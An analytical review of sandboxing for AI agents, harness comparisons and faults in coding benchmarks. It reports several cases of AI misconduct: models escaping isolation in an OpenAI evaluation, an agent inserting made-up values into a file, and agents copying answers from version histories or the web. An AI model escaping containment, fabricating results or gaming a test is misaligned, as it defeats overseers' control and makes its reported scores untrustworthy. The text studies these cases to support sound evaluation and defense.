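How well a sandbox protects its host depends largely on how much of the host's kernel the agent's programs can reach. Programs reach the kernel through system calls, which are requests to do things such as open a file or use the network. Ordinary containers send these calls to the host's kernel, so according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a kernel bug affects every container.

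A hardened container adds a layer between the agent and the host kernel. The best-known example, gVisor, intercepts system calls and handles most of them in a substitute kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor as weaker than a small virtual machine, or microVM, because some calls still reach the host. A microVM has its own minimal kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an agent would also have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its cloud services, is a common choice.

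The start-up times in this table are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng:

| Type | Protection of the host | Start-up | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container (Docker) | Weakest of the three, with a shared kernel | About 300 ms | An image with the task's software |
| Hardened container (gVisor) | Stronger, though some calls reach the host | About 200 ms | The same kind of image |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Strongest, with a separate kernel | About 100 ms | A disk image and a small kernel |

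Compatibility may be a good reason to choose an ordinary container, but startup speed is not, because the strongest option is also the quickest to start. Firecracker needs a host that supports hardware virtualization, and gVisor can cause problems for software that depends on unusual system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. Neither delay is significant for an agent that mostly waits for a model to respond, but slower file reads could push a long test suite past its time limit.

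Obtaining the software usually takes much longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container from an image that the host had not yet downloaded. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack one image layer containing three Python packages. Starting the container and importing the packages took 2.1 seconds.

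A faster method is to load the packages once, save the contents of the computer's memory as a snapshot, and restore the snapshot for each new sandbox. In tests with one package at a time, this took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Sivaraman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the restore times of 50 snapshots. With *S* as the snapshot's size in megabytes, the time in seconds is about

0.32 + 0.0031 *S*.

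A 200-megabyte snapshot would therefore take a little under a second to restore. Including every package an agent might use slows each restore, but any package left out has to be loaded from disk later. For general use, the right packages are hard to predict, since agents imported new ones after their first turn in 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions studied. Choosing them is easier for a repair benchmark, whose builders already know what each project requires.

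Giving every task its own image takes a lot of storage. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, put the images for SWE-bench Verified at 605 gigabytes, or 1.21 gigabytes per task. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) gives 257 gigabytes for the same benchmark. The two papers may have counted compressed files or shared layers differently. Either total is large for a university group's server, though not for a cloud company.

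Instead of a container, Yuan and colleagues give each attempt a private folder that looks to the agent like the entire file system. They fill it from a compressed copy of the project and its Python packages. This reduced storage to 89 gigabytes and average preparation time from about 90 seconds to 24. They trained three small models with each method and scored all of them in the standard containers. The models trained with containers resolved 8.6%, 12.4% and 16.4% of the tasks, and those trained without them resolved 9.2%, 11.8% and 16.8%. With 500 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

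That supports the lighter method for training on ordinary Python projects, but it is little evidence that the method is secure. Its isolation depends partly on *chroot*, the Linux command that confines a program to one folder. Yuan and colleagues call this isolation strong, but Wang and Zheng list *chroot* among the tools that give only weak guarantees. I would be wary of using this method with an agent that might try to get out.

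*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* describes the opposite approach, in which all tasks share a single image of about 1.1 gigabytes and each agent installs whatever else it needs. Each sandbox uses about 50 megabytes of memory when idle and 200 at its peak, so one large server can run 512 at once. However, because agents install software during the attempt, package versions can again differ between evaluation runs.

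*MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Apple's macOS, starts every task with a clean copy of a full desktop system without duplicating the whole disk. All attempts share a 52-gigabyte disk image. Each attempt stores only its own changes, about 1 gigabyte, which the evaluator deletes afterwards. This cut the start-up time from about five minutes to under 30 seconds.

### Matching the sandbox to the risk

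UK AISI offers evaluators Docker for getting started, Kubernetes (a system for managing many containers) for larger and more complex environments, and full virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Its guidance treats tool access, host protection and network access as separate decisions. A virtual machine with an open internet connection may protect the host well but still let a coding agent look up the published fix.

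In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a security incident in which models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and gained access to outside systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company has since introduced more isolated sandboxes for model-written code and stricter network controls, so that a single compromised component should not open a route to the internet. It is also expanding automated tests of these boundaries and now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

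## 2025 and 2026: the same model in different harnesses

In July 2025, the SWE-bench team released mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python with none of SWE-agent's special commands. According to SWE-bench, it scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with SWE-agent's 12.47% on the full benchmark in 2024. The models and the tasks had both changed, so the two scores can't be used to compare the harnesses. Nor can most published scores be used to tell how much a harness still matters when the model is good, because, as Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), coding benchmarks combine the effects of the model, the harness and the environment in one number.

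### A harness of about 100 lines

mini-SWE-agent gives the model a bash shell and nothing else. The project's own description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, explains that the saved trajectory is identical to the messages the model receives, which makes failures easier to trace. Each command also runs in a new process, so a change of folder does not carry over to the next command as it does in OpenHands. In return, no long-running shell session can break, and a developer can move the agent into a container by replacing a single function call.

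The argument for such a small harness is that stronger models need less help. SWE-agent's commands added 7 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench Lite, but a model that can already find code with ordinary search commands and edit it with short scripts should gain less from special ones. The 65% score fits this argument and shows that an agent can score high without elaborate tools. Finding out whether such tools would have raised the score further would require running the same model in a fuller harness.

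The SWE-bench team mainly uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models. Its full ranking for SWE-bench Verified includes systems of every kind, some of which make several attempts at a task and review them. For its Bash Only ranking, the team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent for what it calls an "apples-to-apples comparison". Vals AI, another evaluator, adopted a shell-only harness for the same reason. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE, a newer set of 113 coding problems, also uses mini-SWE-agent. However, a model whose developer trained it with other tools may do worse in a plain shell than in normal use.

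To select difficult tasks, Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* has models from three companies attempt each candidate task in two harnesses, the company's own command-line agent and a shared one called Terminus-2. Each of the six combinations makes three attempts, and a task remains a candidate only if at most 6 of the 18 attempts succeed. Using two harnesses makes it less likely that a task looks hard only because one of them handles it badly.

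### 21,730 attempts

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* varies the model, the harness and the benchmark together. It reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total. Its software treats an agent as a single Python function that receives tasks and returns answers, so the same agent can run on several benchmarks. The software also records the cost of every model call and spreads the attempts over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

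Two of the benchmarks provide a matched comparison between a specialized harness and a generalist one. CORE-Bench Hard asks an agent to reproduce the results of published research from its code, and SWE-bench Verified Mini contains 50 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The specialized harness scored higher in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench. If the two harnesses were equally good, the specialized one would win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time, and at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time. This is convincing evidence of an advantage on SWE-bench but only suggestive on CORE-Bench. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these figures imply, because all 12 runs used the same tasks and some used the same model at two levels of reasoning effort.

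The specialized harness for SWE-bench was SWE-agent, and the models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are much stronger than the GPT-4 Turbo used in the original experiments. So a purpose-built interface could still help a strong model in 2025. However, SWE-agent beat a general-purpose harness with its own prompts and tools, and a plain shell might have done better than that harness.

The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, but part of that saving may not be real. The researchers calculated SWE-agent's costs at full price, although model providers charge less for the stored prompts it reuses.

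On Online Mind2Web, a test of browsing on live websites, the better harness depended on the model. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, which controls the browser through Playwright, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. An evaluator who tested all the models in only one of these harnesses would have favored one company's models. The paper also reports that one agent cost $171 to run on this benchmark and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy was within two points. The cheaper agent ran GPT-5 in SeeAct and the other ran Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the harness.

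Keeping the model the same was difficult. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, switched to a newer version of DeepSeek R1 without changing the name that programs use to request it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, could by default send one call to a copy of a model that stores each number in 4 bits and the next call to an 8-bit copy. Two runs that list the same model can therefore use different versions of it. The researchers also ran most combinations only once because repeats would have cost too much.

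### What the logs contained

The researchers then searched 1,634 trajectories from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to look for specified behavior. People checked samples of the flagged cases and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the question. This check can reveal false alarms but not cases Docent missed.

Some agents took shortcuts. In eight attempts at AssistantBench, a set of research questions for web agents, the agent came across the benchmark's answers online, although it did not always use them. One agent on CORE-Bench could not get a research program to run, so it edited the file to include made-up values.

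Other failures came from the harness or the environment. In roughly 40% of failed attempts, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing software package. On AssistantBench, Docent flagged an obstacle in 56% of failures and 2% of successes. This comparison is weak because Docent's instructions were to flag only attempts that ended without a final answer, so successes were unlikely to be flagged. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Docent flagged obstacles in 44% of failures and 28% of successes, which suggests that many agents got around them.

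Some models lost points on AssistantBench because its instructions conflicted with those of the browsing harness. AssistantBench tells an agent to return a blank answer if it cannot find the information, but the harness told the agent to return some text and mark the task as unsuccessful. Some models followed the harness and explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer.

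The most serious fault was in a harness from τ-bench's official code, used for the airline tasks. Docent's reports led the researchers to discover that the worked examples in its prompt came from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on the runs and had to discard the scores. The trajectories still showed mistakes that a success rate would not capture. In one, a customer had a budget of $1,000, and the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. It scored zero, the same as if it had declined to book.

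In the logs, agents that checked their results, for example by writing a test, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. A better harness might therefore encourage checking. But checking may not be the cause of the success, because an agent has more opportunity to check its work when the task is already going well.

### Reasoning effort and the rebuilt OpenHands

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they respond. The leaderboard's researchers compared a low or zero setting with a high one for four models, in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The paper's summary says that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but its results section reports only that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of the 36. If the setting made no difference, the higher one would fail to improve accuracy at least half the time, so 21 of 36 is about what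 chance would produce. The experiment is evidence against a large, dependable benefit, but it isn't evidence that more reasoning reduces accuracy. The high setting was also modest for the Claude models, at 4,096 tokens.

Reasoning is nevertheless the OpenHands team's explanation for the largest difference between its old and new architectures. Wang and colleagues ran two Claude models in both versions on SWE-bench Verified:

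| Model | V0, old (%) | V1, new (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 72.8 |

The standard error of the 8.2-point gain is about 2.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The equal scores for Sonnet 4 suggest that the redesign did little harm, though a true difference of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone undetected.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to extended thinking, in which a Claude model writes out long reasoning before it acts. V1 can store this reasoning in its event log, and they say adding the feature to V0 would have taken significant work. The explanation is plausible but untested. V1 also differs from V0 in many other ways, and nothing in the leaderboard's results suggests that reasoning alone would add 8 points. Running Sonnet 4.5 in V1 with extended thinking turned off would test the explanation directly.

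Whatever the cause, the choice of harness changed which of the two models scored higher. The newer model scored 3.4 points below the older one in V0 and 4.8 points above it in V1.

### One harness, many models

The OpenHands Index reverses the matched comparison by running different models in one harness, the V1 SDK. OpenHands (2026) launched it in January with nine models, mainly to help its users decide which one to run. The team looked at how people used its hosted service, picked five common kinds of work and chose one benchmark for each. The index is the plain average of the five scores.

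Wang and colleagues give the two best results for each kind of work, from 14 models available by early 2026:

| Kind of work | Benchmark | Best model | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing reported problems | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.6% | GPT-5.4, 75.6% |
| Writing software from scratch | Commit0 | GPT-5.4, 56.2% | Claude Opus 4.6, 56.2% |
| Improving web interfaces | SWE-bench Multimodal | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44.1% | Claude Opus 4.6, 41.8% |
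| Writing tests that reproduce a bug | SWT-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6, 78.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 78.5% |
| Finding information | GAIA | Claude Opus 4.6, 80.0% | GPT-5.4, 78.8% |

Most of these gaps are too small to rank the top two models. The Commit0 result is also uncertain. The paper's text gives GPT-5.4 a score of 62.5%, 12.5 points ahead of the next model, but its table shows a tie. Apart from rounding, all of these scores are multiples of 6.25 points, consistent with a test of 16 tasks. If the test has 16 tasks, the text and table differ by one task for GPT-5.4, and each Commit0 task moves a model's overall index by 1.25 points.

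By 2 June 2026, the index had these leaders, including the two best models with openly available weights:

| Model | Index (%) | SDK version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.9 | 1.18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.2 | 1.11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.7 | 1.11.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 1.18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.3 | 1.13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.6 | 1.8.3 |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 58.2 | 1.11.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 57.1 | 1.11.5 |

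The last column shows that the harness was not quite fixed, because the team tests each model with the SDK version current at the time. The comparison between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is fair, since both ran in version 1.18.1. But the 11-point rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 may include some improvement in OpenHands. Rerunning an old model in each new version would separate improvements in the harness from improvements in the models.

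A model's performance on a particular kind of work can matter more to a user than its average score. Three months after the launch, Michelini and Neubig reported in *The OpenHands Index* that many models did well at repairing Python projects, while Claude and GPT models stood out on long projects started from scratch. Claude was far ahead at writing tests, and GPT was best at finding information. GLM-5.1 came close to the top on web interfaces, where open models had struggled before.

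The index also records cost and time. Michelini and Neubig say DeepSeek V3.2 costs a tenth as much as Claude and call its results very solid. At the launch, the OpenHands team found that Claude Opus 4.5 finished tasks faster than the other models, partly, they said, because it often requested several tool calls at once. On the from-scratch projects, GPT-5.2 Codex ran for twice as long as Opus and succeeded much more often.

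### Harness comparisons in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares complete coding agents in its Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes version 2.1, from November 2026, which averages three benchmarks:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 changes to real open-source projects. The grader checks whether a maintainer would accept the change. An attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check, and otherwise between 70% and 100%.
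- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 command-line tasks, which an agent passes or fails.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about how a project's code behaves. An answer must satisfy every item on a list of criteria, and a model judges each item five times.

Each agent attempts every task three times, for 966 attempts in all. This is much better than the single runs used in most earlier comparisons. Scores from different months are not comparable, though, because the company replaced or revised all three parts within six months of the first version, which appeared in May 2026.

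Artificial Analysis first compared harnesses by running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode (*Benchmarks de agentes de programación*). The November comparison uses two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, both at maximum reasoning effort. For every harness except Devin CLI, Artificial Analysis hosts GLM-5.3-Flash itself so that a provider can't change the model unannounced. Devin CLI runs both models on the servers of its developer, Cognition.

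Each harness runs with the settings that its developer or Z.ai, the model's maker, has published for GLM-5.3-Flash, or with its default settings if neither has published any. The runs with GPT-6 Luna use the same settings, which keeps each harness constant across the two models, but a harness adjusted for GLM could do worse with Luna as a result.

In the wider index, a score listed under one model can include another model's work. When a model refuses a task on safety grounds, some harnesses hand the task to another model, and Artificial Analysis scores the finished attempt like any other. The company publishes how often this happens, so readers can see where it might matter.

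imec, a Belgian research center, ran a smaller experiment with one of the same models. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* compares Claude Code, Codex and Pi, each with default settings, on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The costs are for renting the processors that ran the model:

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Input tokens (millions) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 33 | 446 | 10.26 |
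| Qwen3.8-27B | Codex | 31 | 331 | about 9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi | 28 | 349 | 10.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 32 | 480 | 45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex | 33 | 192 | 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Pi | 32 | 366 | 45 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved as many tasks as the others at about half the cost. It sent the model much less text and finished in 1.3 hours instead of 2.5. Dividing the total cost by the number of tasks solved gives about $0.69 per task for Codex and $1.41 for Claude Code. imec reports $0.35 and $0.70 per resolved task because it divided by all 64 tasks.

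imec concludes that the choice among these harnesses barely affects how many tasks an agent solves. The results are consistent with that, but they are also consistent with a sizeable effect. With 64 tasks, the standard error of a difference is nearly 9 points, so the test could easily miss a gap like the 9.5 points that separated two harnesses running Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Larger effects certainly occur, as Li and colleagues found when they ran Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands and PI.

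Pi's figures in the table are also flattering, because imec left out runs in which one or two of Pi's agents got stuck in a loop and produced repetitive nonsense until they reached a four-hour limit. imec expected a fix, but a user at the time would have had to pay for those runs.

### What a sandbox adds outside coding

Nearly all these comparisons concern software, where an agent needs a computer. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* tests whether a computer also helps with other work. Researchers gave seven models questions in six areas and had each model answer both directly and with access to a sandbox. The sandbox had only three tools, for running shell commands, editing files and finishing the task. It contained Python and some common scientific packages, and models could install other software from the internet.

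The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, when a model had the sandbox:

| Model | Math | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
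| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 cases, and the trajectories show some of the reasons. Asked to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common, the model wrote a script that counted characters and checked for repeated words, then revised its sentences until they passed. In a chemistry task that gave only the names of compounds, the model installed a program that converts names into molecular structures. For questions about long reports, it searched the files for relevant passages instead of reading everything, and the sandbox cut token use on such tasks by up to a factor of eight.

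The paper says that strong models gained in every area, but in its table GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine and MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 at following instructions. The claim is also partly circular, because in their case studies the researchers define a strong model as one that does better with the sandbox than without it.

Internet access makes the gains harder to interpret because the model could look things up in the sandbox but not when answering directly. The researchers reworded the questions to make the answers harder to find and read a sample of trajectories for signs of cheating. They did not separate the benefit of running code from that of looking things up online. Code is the more likely cause of the gains in math and character counting.

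The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, did worse in four of the six areas. GPT-3.5 had the same trouble in OpenHands in 2024. Training can apparently fix this. The researchers trained models in the sandbox on general questions whose background material was in files, so that the models had to explore to answer. After this training, weaker models did much better with the sandbox than without it, and they also improved when they answered directly. Whether a harness helps a model therefore depends partly on whether the model has practiced with something like it.

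### Success twenty times in a row

An average success rate does not measure whether an agent can repeat a success. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding twenty times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed in about 99.5% of attempts.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test of this kind of reliability. The test has 507 tasks in five areas of business, such as travel and car insurance, and 12 models attempted each task 20 times. In one task, a model plays a customer who wants a quiet hotel room, away from elevators and ice machines, and gives the booking reference only when the agent asks for it. The attempt passes if the booking contains the preference, the support ticket is marked solved, and the reply explains that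 the hotel cannot guarantee the room. A program checks the records and a model checks the reply. Every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the records.

If *p*ᵢ is the chance that the agent succeeds at task *i*, and there are *N* tasks, the test estimates three quantities:

- The average success rate, pass@1, is the mean of *p*ᵢ over the *N* tasks.
- The chance of at least one success in 20, pass@20, is the mean of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)²⁰.
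- The chance of 20 successes in 20, pass^20, is the mean of *p*ᵢ²⁰.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average, at 65.4%. It succeeded 20 times in a row on 128 of the 507 tasks, or 25.3%, and never succeeded on 45. If every task had been equally hard for it, the chance of 20 successes in a row would have been 0.654²⁰, or about 0.02%, so it would probably not have managed this on any task. It also should have solved every task at least once. The tasks actually varied in difficulty. An agent that always passes half of its tasks and passes the rest 30% of the time also averages 65%, but it succeeds 20 times in a row on about half. The calculation with 90% therefore applies to a single task but not to a benchmark's average.

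Two models with nearly the same average can differ greatly in reliability:

| Model | Average success (%) | At least once in 20 (%) | All 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 91.1 | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9 | 70.0 | 13.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.7 | 84.2 | 3.2 |

Kimi solved about 427 tasks at least once and Claude about 355, but Claude solved about 70 tasks every time and Kimi only 16. Kimi would be better if someone could check several attempts and keep a good one. Claude would be better for a company that processes each request once, provided the company used Claude only for the kinds of request it handles reliably.

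An agent that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could still be unreliable, since one that fails one time in seven has about a 5% chance of doing the same. Some of the variation may also come from the simulated customer, which is a model and may phrase its answers differently each time.

Microsoft sorted the failed attempts by their main cause. In 77.5%, a tool returned an error or a lookup found nothing, and the agent did not recover. In 12.1%, the agent changed the wrong record or entered the wrong value, and in 2.5% it never attempted the change. The remaining 7.9% failed because of what the agent told the customer. Microsoft recommends that the agent's loop interpret every tool result, change the plan after a failed action and check the records before reporting success. A developer could build some of these steps into the harness. GPT-5.4 solved 91% of the tasks at least once but averaged 65%,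 so it could often complete a task that it had failed on another attempt. A harness that caught those failures could raise its score without any change to the model.

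## 2025 and 2026: coding tests are found faulty, repaired and replaced

Comparisons of models and harnesses assume that a passing grade means the agent did the work. In 2026, several teams checked this assumption for the most widely used coding tests and found serious faults. A coding score can mislead in three ways:

- The answer is within the agent's reach, for example in a file or on a website that it can open.
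- The model saw the answer in training, which researchers call contamination.
- The tests are wrong, so they reject correct work or accept incorrect work.

Leaks and contamination inflate scores, while faulty tests can raise or lower them. A benchmark's builders can fix leaks and faulty tests, but they can't remove an answer that a model has already learned in training.

### Deleted code in the project's history

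*Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 54 Python libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The researchers emptied each library's public functions and deleted the private ones. An agent receives what is left, the documentation and the tests, and has to write the missing code. The researchers restricted access to the original projects on the web to prevent copying.

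The OpenHands Index uses Commit0 to test how well agents write software from scratch. Neubig (2026) explains in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* that the setup copied each project with its version history, the record of every earlier state of the code. The deleted functions were still in that record, so an agent could copy them back.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University discovered the leak with a tool that compares how different models behave. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe how it works:

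1. Hodoscope splits trajectories into single actions. A model describes each action in general terms, leaving out details of the particular project.
2. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar actions get similar numbers. Hodoscope uses these to place every action on a flat map.
3. For each group of trajectories, such as all those from one model, Hodoscope estimates how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups.
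4. A person opens a few actions where the difference is large and decides whether anything is wrong.

If there are *K* groups and *f*_g(*p*) is the density of group *g* at point *p* on the map, the difference is

Δ_g(*p*) = *f*_g(*p*) − (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ *f*_h(*p*),

where the sum runs over every other group *h*. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, actions that read the project's history stood out. When the researchers opened some of them, they saw the agent finding the original code and copying it. None of the paper's three investigations took more than ten minutes of reading or more than 12 actions.

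Hodoscope saved little reading in this case. A clear instance of copying came first in its suggested order and would have come about sixth in a random order, so almost anyone who read a few of MiniMax-M2.5's actions would have found the problem. The tool helped more with a similar leak in an outdated copy of SWE-bench, where only 2% of one model's actions touched the history and the first instance came about third instead of 29th.

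A model acting as judge may not notice such a leak. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up a SWE-bench repair in the history, it called the step routine. It recognized the problem only after reading a report that described the flaw. Hodoscope can work without a description of the flaw, but it depends on differences between the groups it compares. If every model had read the history equally often, comparing the models would not have revealed the leak.

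The repair was simple: copy each project without its history. Neubig gives the scores and run times of five models before and after this change. The numbers of libraries follow from the percentages:

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Libraries solved | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5 | 50.0 | 10 → 8 | 838 → 1,079 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0 | 18.8 | 8 → 3 | 376 → 1,404 |
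| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2 | 18.8 | 5 → 3 | 1,411 → 1,033 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 4 → 2 | 826 → 2,947 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8 | 6.2 | 3 → 1 | 2,314 → 2,921 |

### What sixteen libraries can show

Zhao and colleagues also made a "lite" set of 16 libraries. OpenHands almost certainly uses that set, since its Commit0 scores move in steps of 6.25 points, which is one library out of 16. MiniMax-M2.5 therefore lost five libraries, and each of the other models lost two.

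The drops of two libraries are weak evidence of copying, because a model could easily solve two fewer on a second run by chance and the published table contains only models whose scores fell. DeepSeek's model even ran faster after the repair, the opposite of what one would expect if copying had been saving it work. The evidence about MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because the logs show the copying and its run time nearly quadrupled after the history was removed.

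The leak had also put MiniMax-M2.5 three libraries ahead of DeepSeek's model, and the two tied after the repair. Because the OpenHands Index averages five benchmarks, the leak had added more than 6 points to MiniMax-M2.5's overall score.

Even without a leak, 16 libraries are too few to rank similar models. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is 12.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 75%. By the unpaired formula, two such models would have to differ by about 35 points, or between five and six libraries, for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

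The test is also becoming too easy for the strongest models. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol earned a perfect score on 12 of the 16 libraries, so a better system could show an improvement on only four. Using all 54 libraries would help, but it would cost more.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench grades an agent with tests that developers wrote for their own fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents the result and the company's decision to stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

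The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They required details of one particular solution and rejected others that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for behavior that the task never mentioned.
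- Another 5.1% had other problems.

One task concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests load a new function called *get_annotation*, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. OpenAI's reviewers had tried to remove such tasks in 2024 but missed this one. Another task comes from a developer's change that fixed three problems in the math library SymPy. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

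The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of those 82 could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models were already close to that. Because the audit looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, it was better suited to finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept incorrect work.

Some models solved tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including 31 solved by GPT-5.2. The tests for one of these 31 required a parameter called *edit_only*, which the task did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the web framework Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

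To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the developer's fix or exact details of the task's wording for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many, or how much this raised their scores. A model that can recite a repair under persistent questioning might not use it when working normally. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 suspicious tasks from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

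Contamination distorts a comparison of two harnesses less when both run the same model, because the model has memorized the same material in each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain in the rebuilt OpenHands is therefore harder to attribute to memorization than a difference between two models would be.

### SWE-bench Pro is repaired

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its public part had 731 tasks from 11 projects. The tasks required longer code changes than those in SWE-bench, and people had written requirements for each one. Within eight months, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it.

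OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two parallel reviews. In one, investigator agents studied the tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, which left 200 tasks classed as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as thoroughly, so the true share could be higher.

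Narrow and wide tests were common again, and two more faults appeared. Some tests were so weak that incomplete work could pass, and some instructions pointed towards the wrong behavior. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1%. Agents that audit benchmarks may therefore be too lenient about weak tests.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

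*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), released in October, presents a revised version with 642 tasks. The team repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and retired 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30% because the two count different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the grader from running unrelated tests. Another 15 got new wording that fixed no defect. The team's own audits flagged 200 tasks as suspect, a share much closer to OpenAI's figure.

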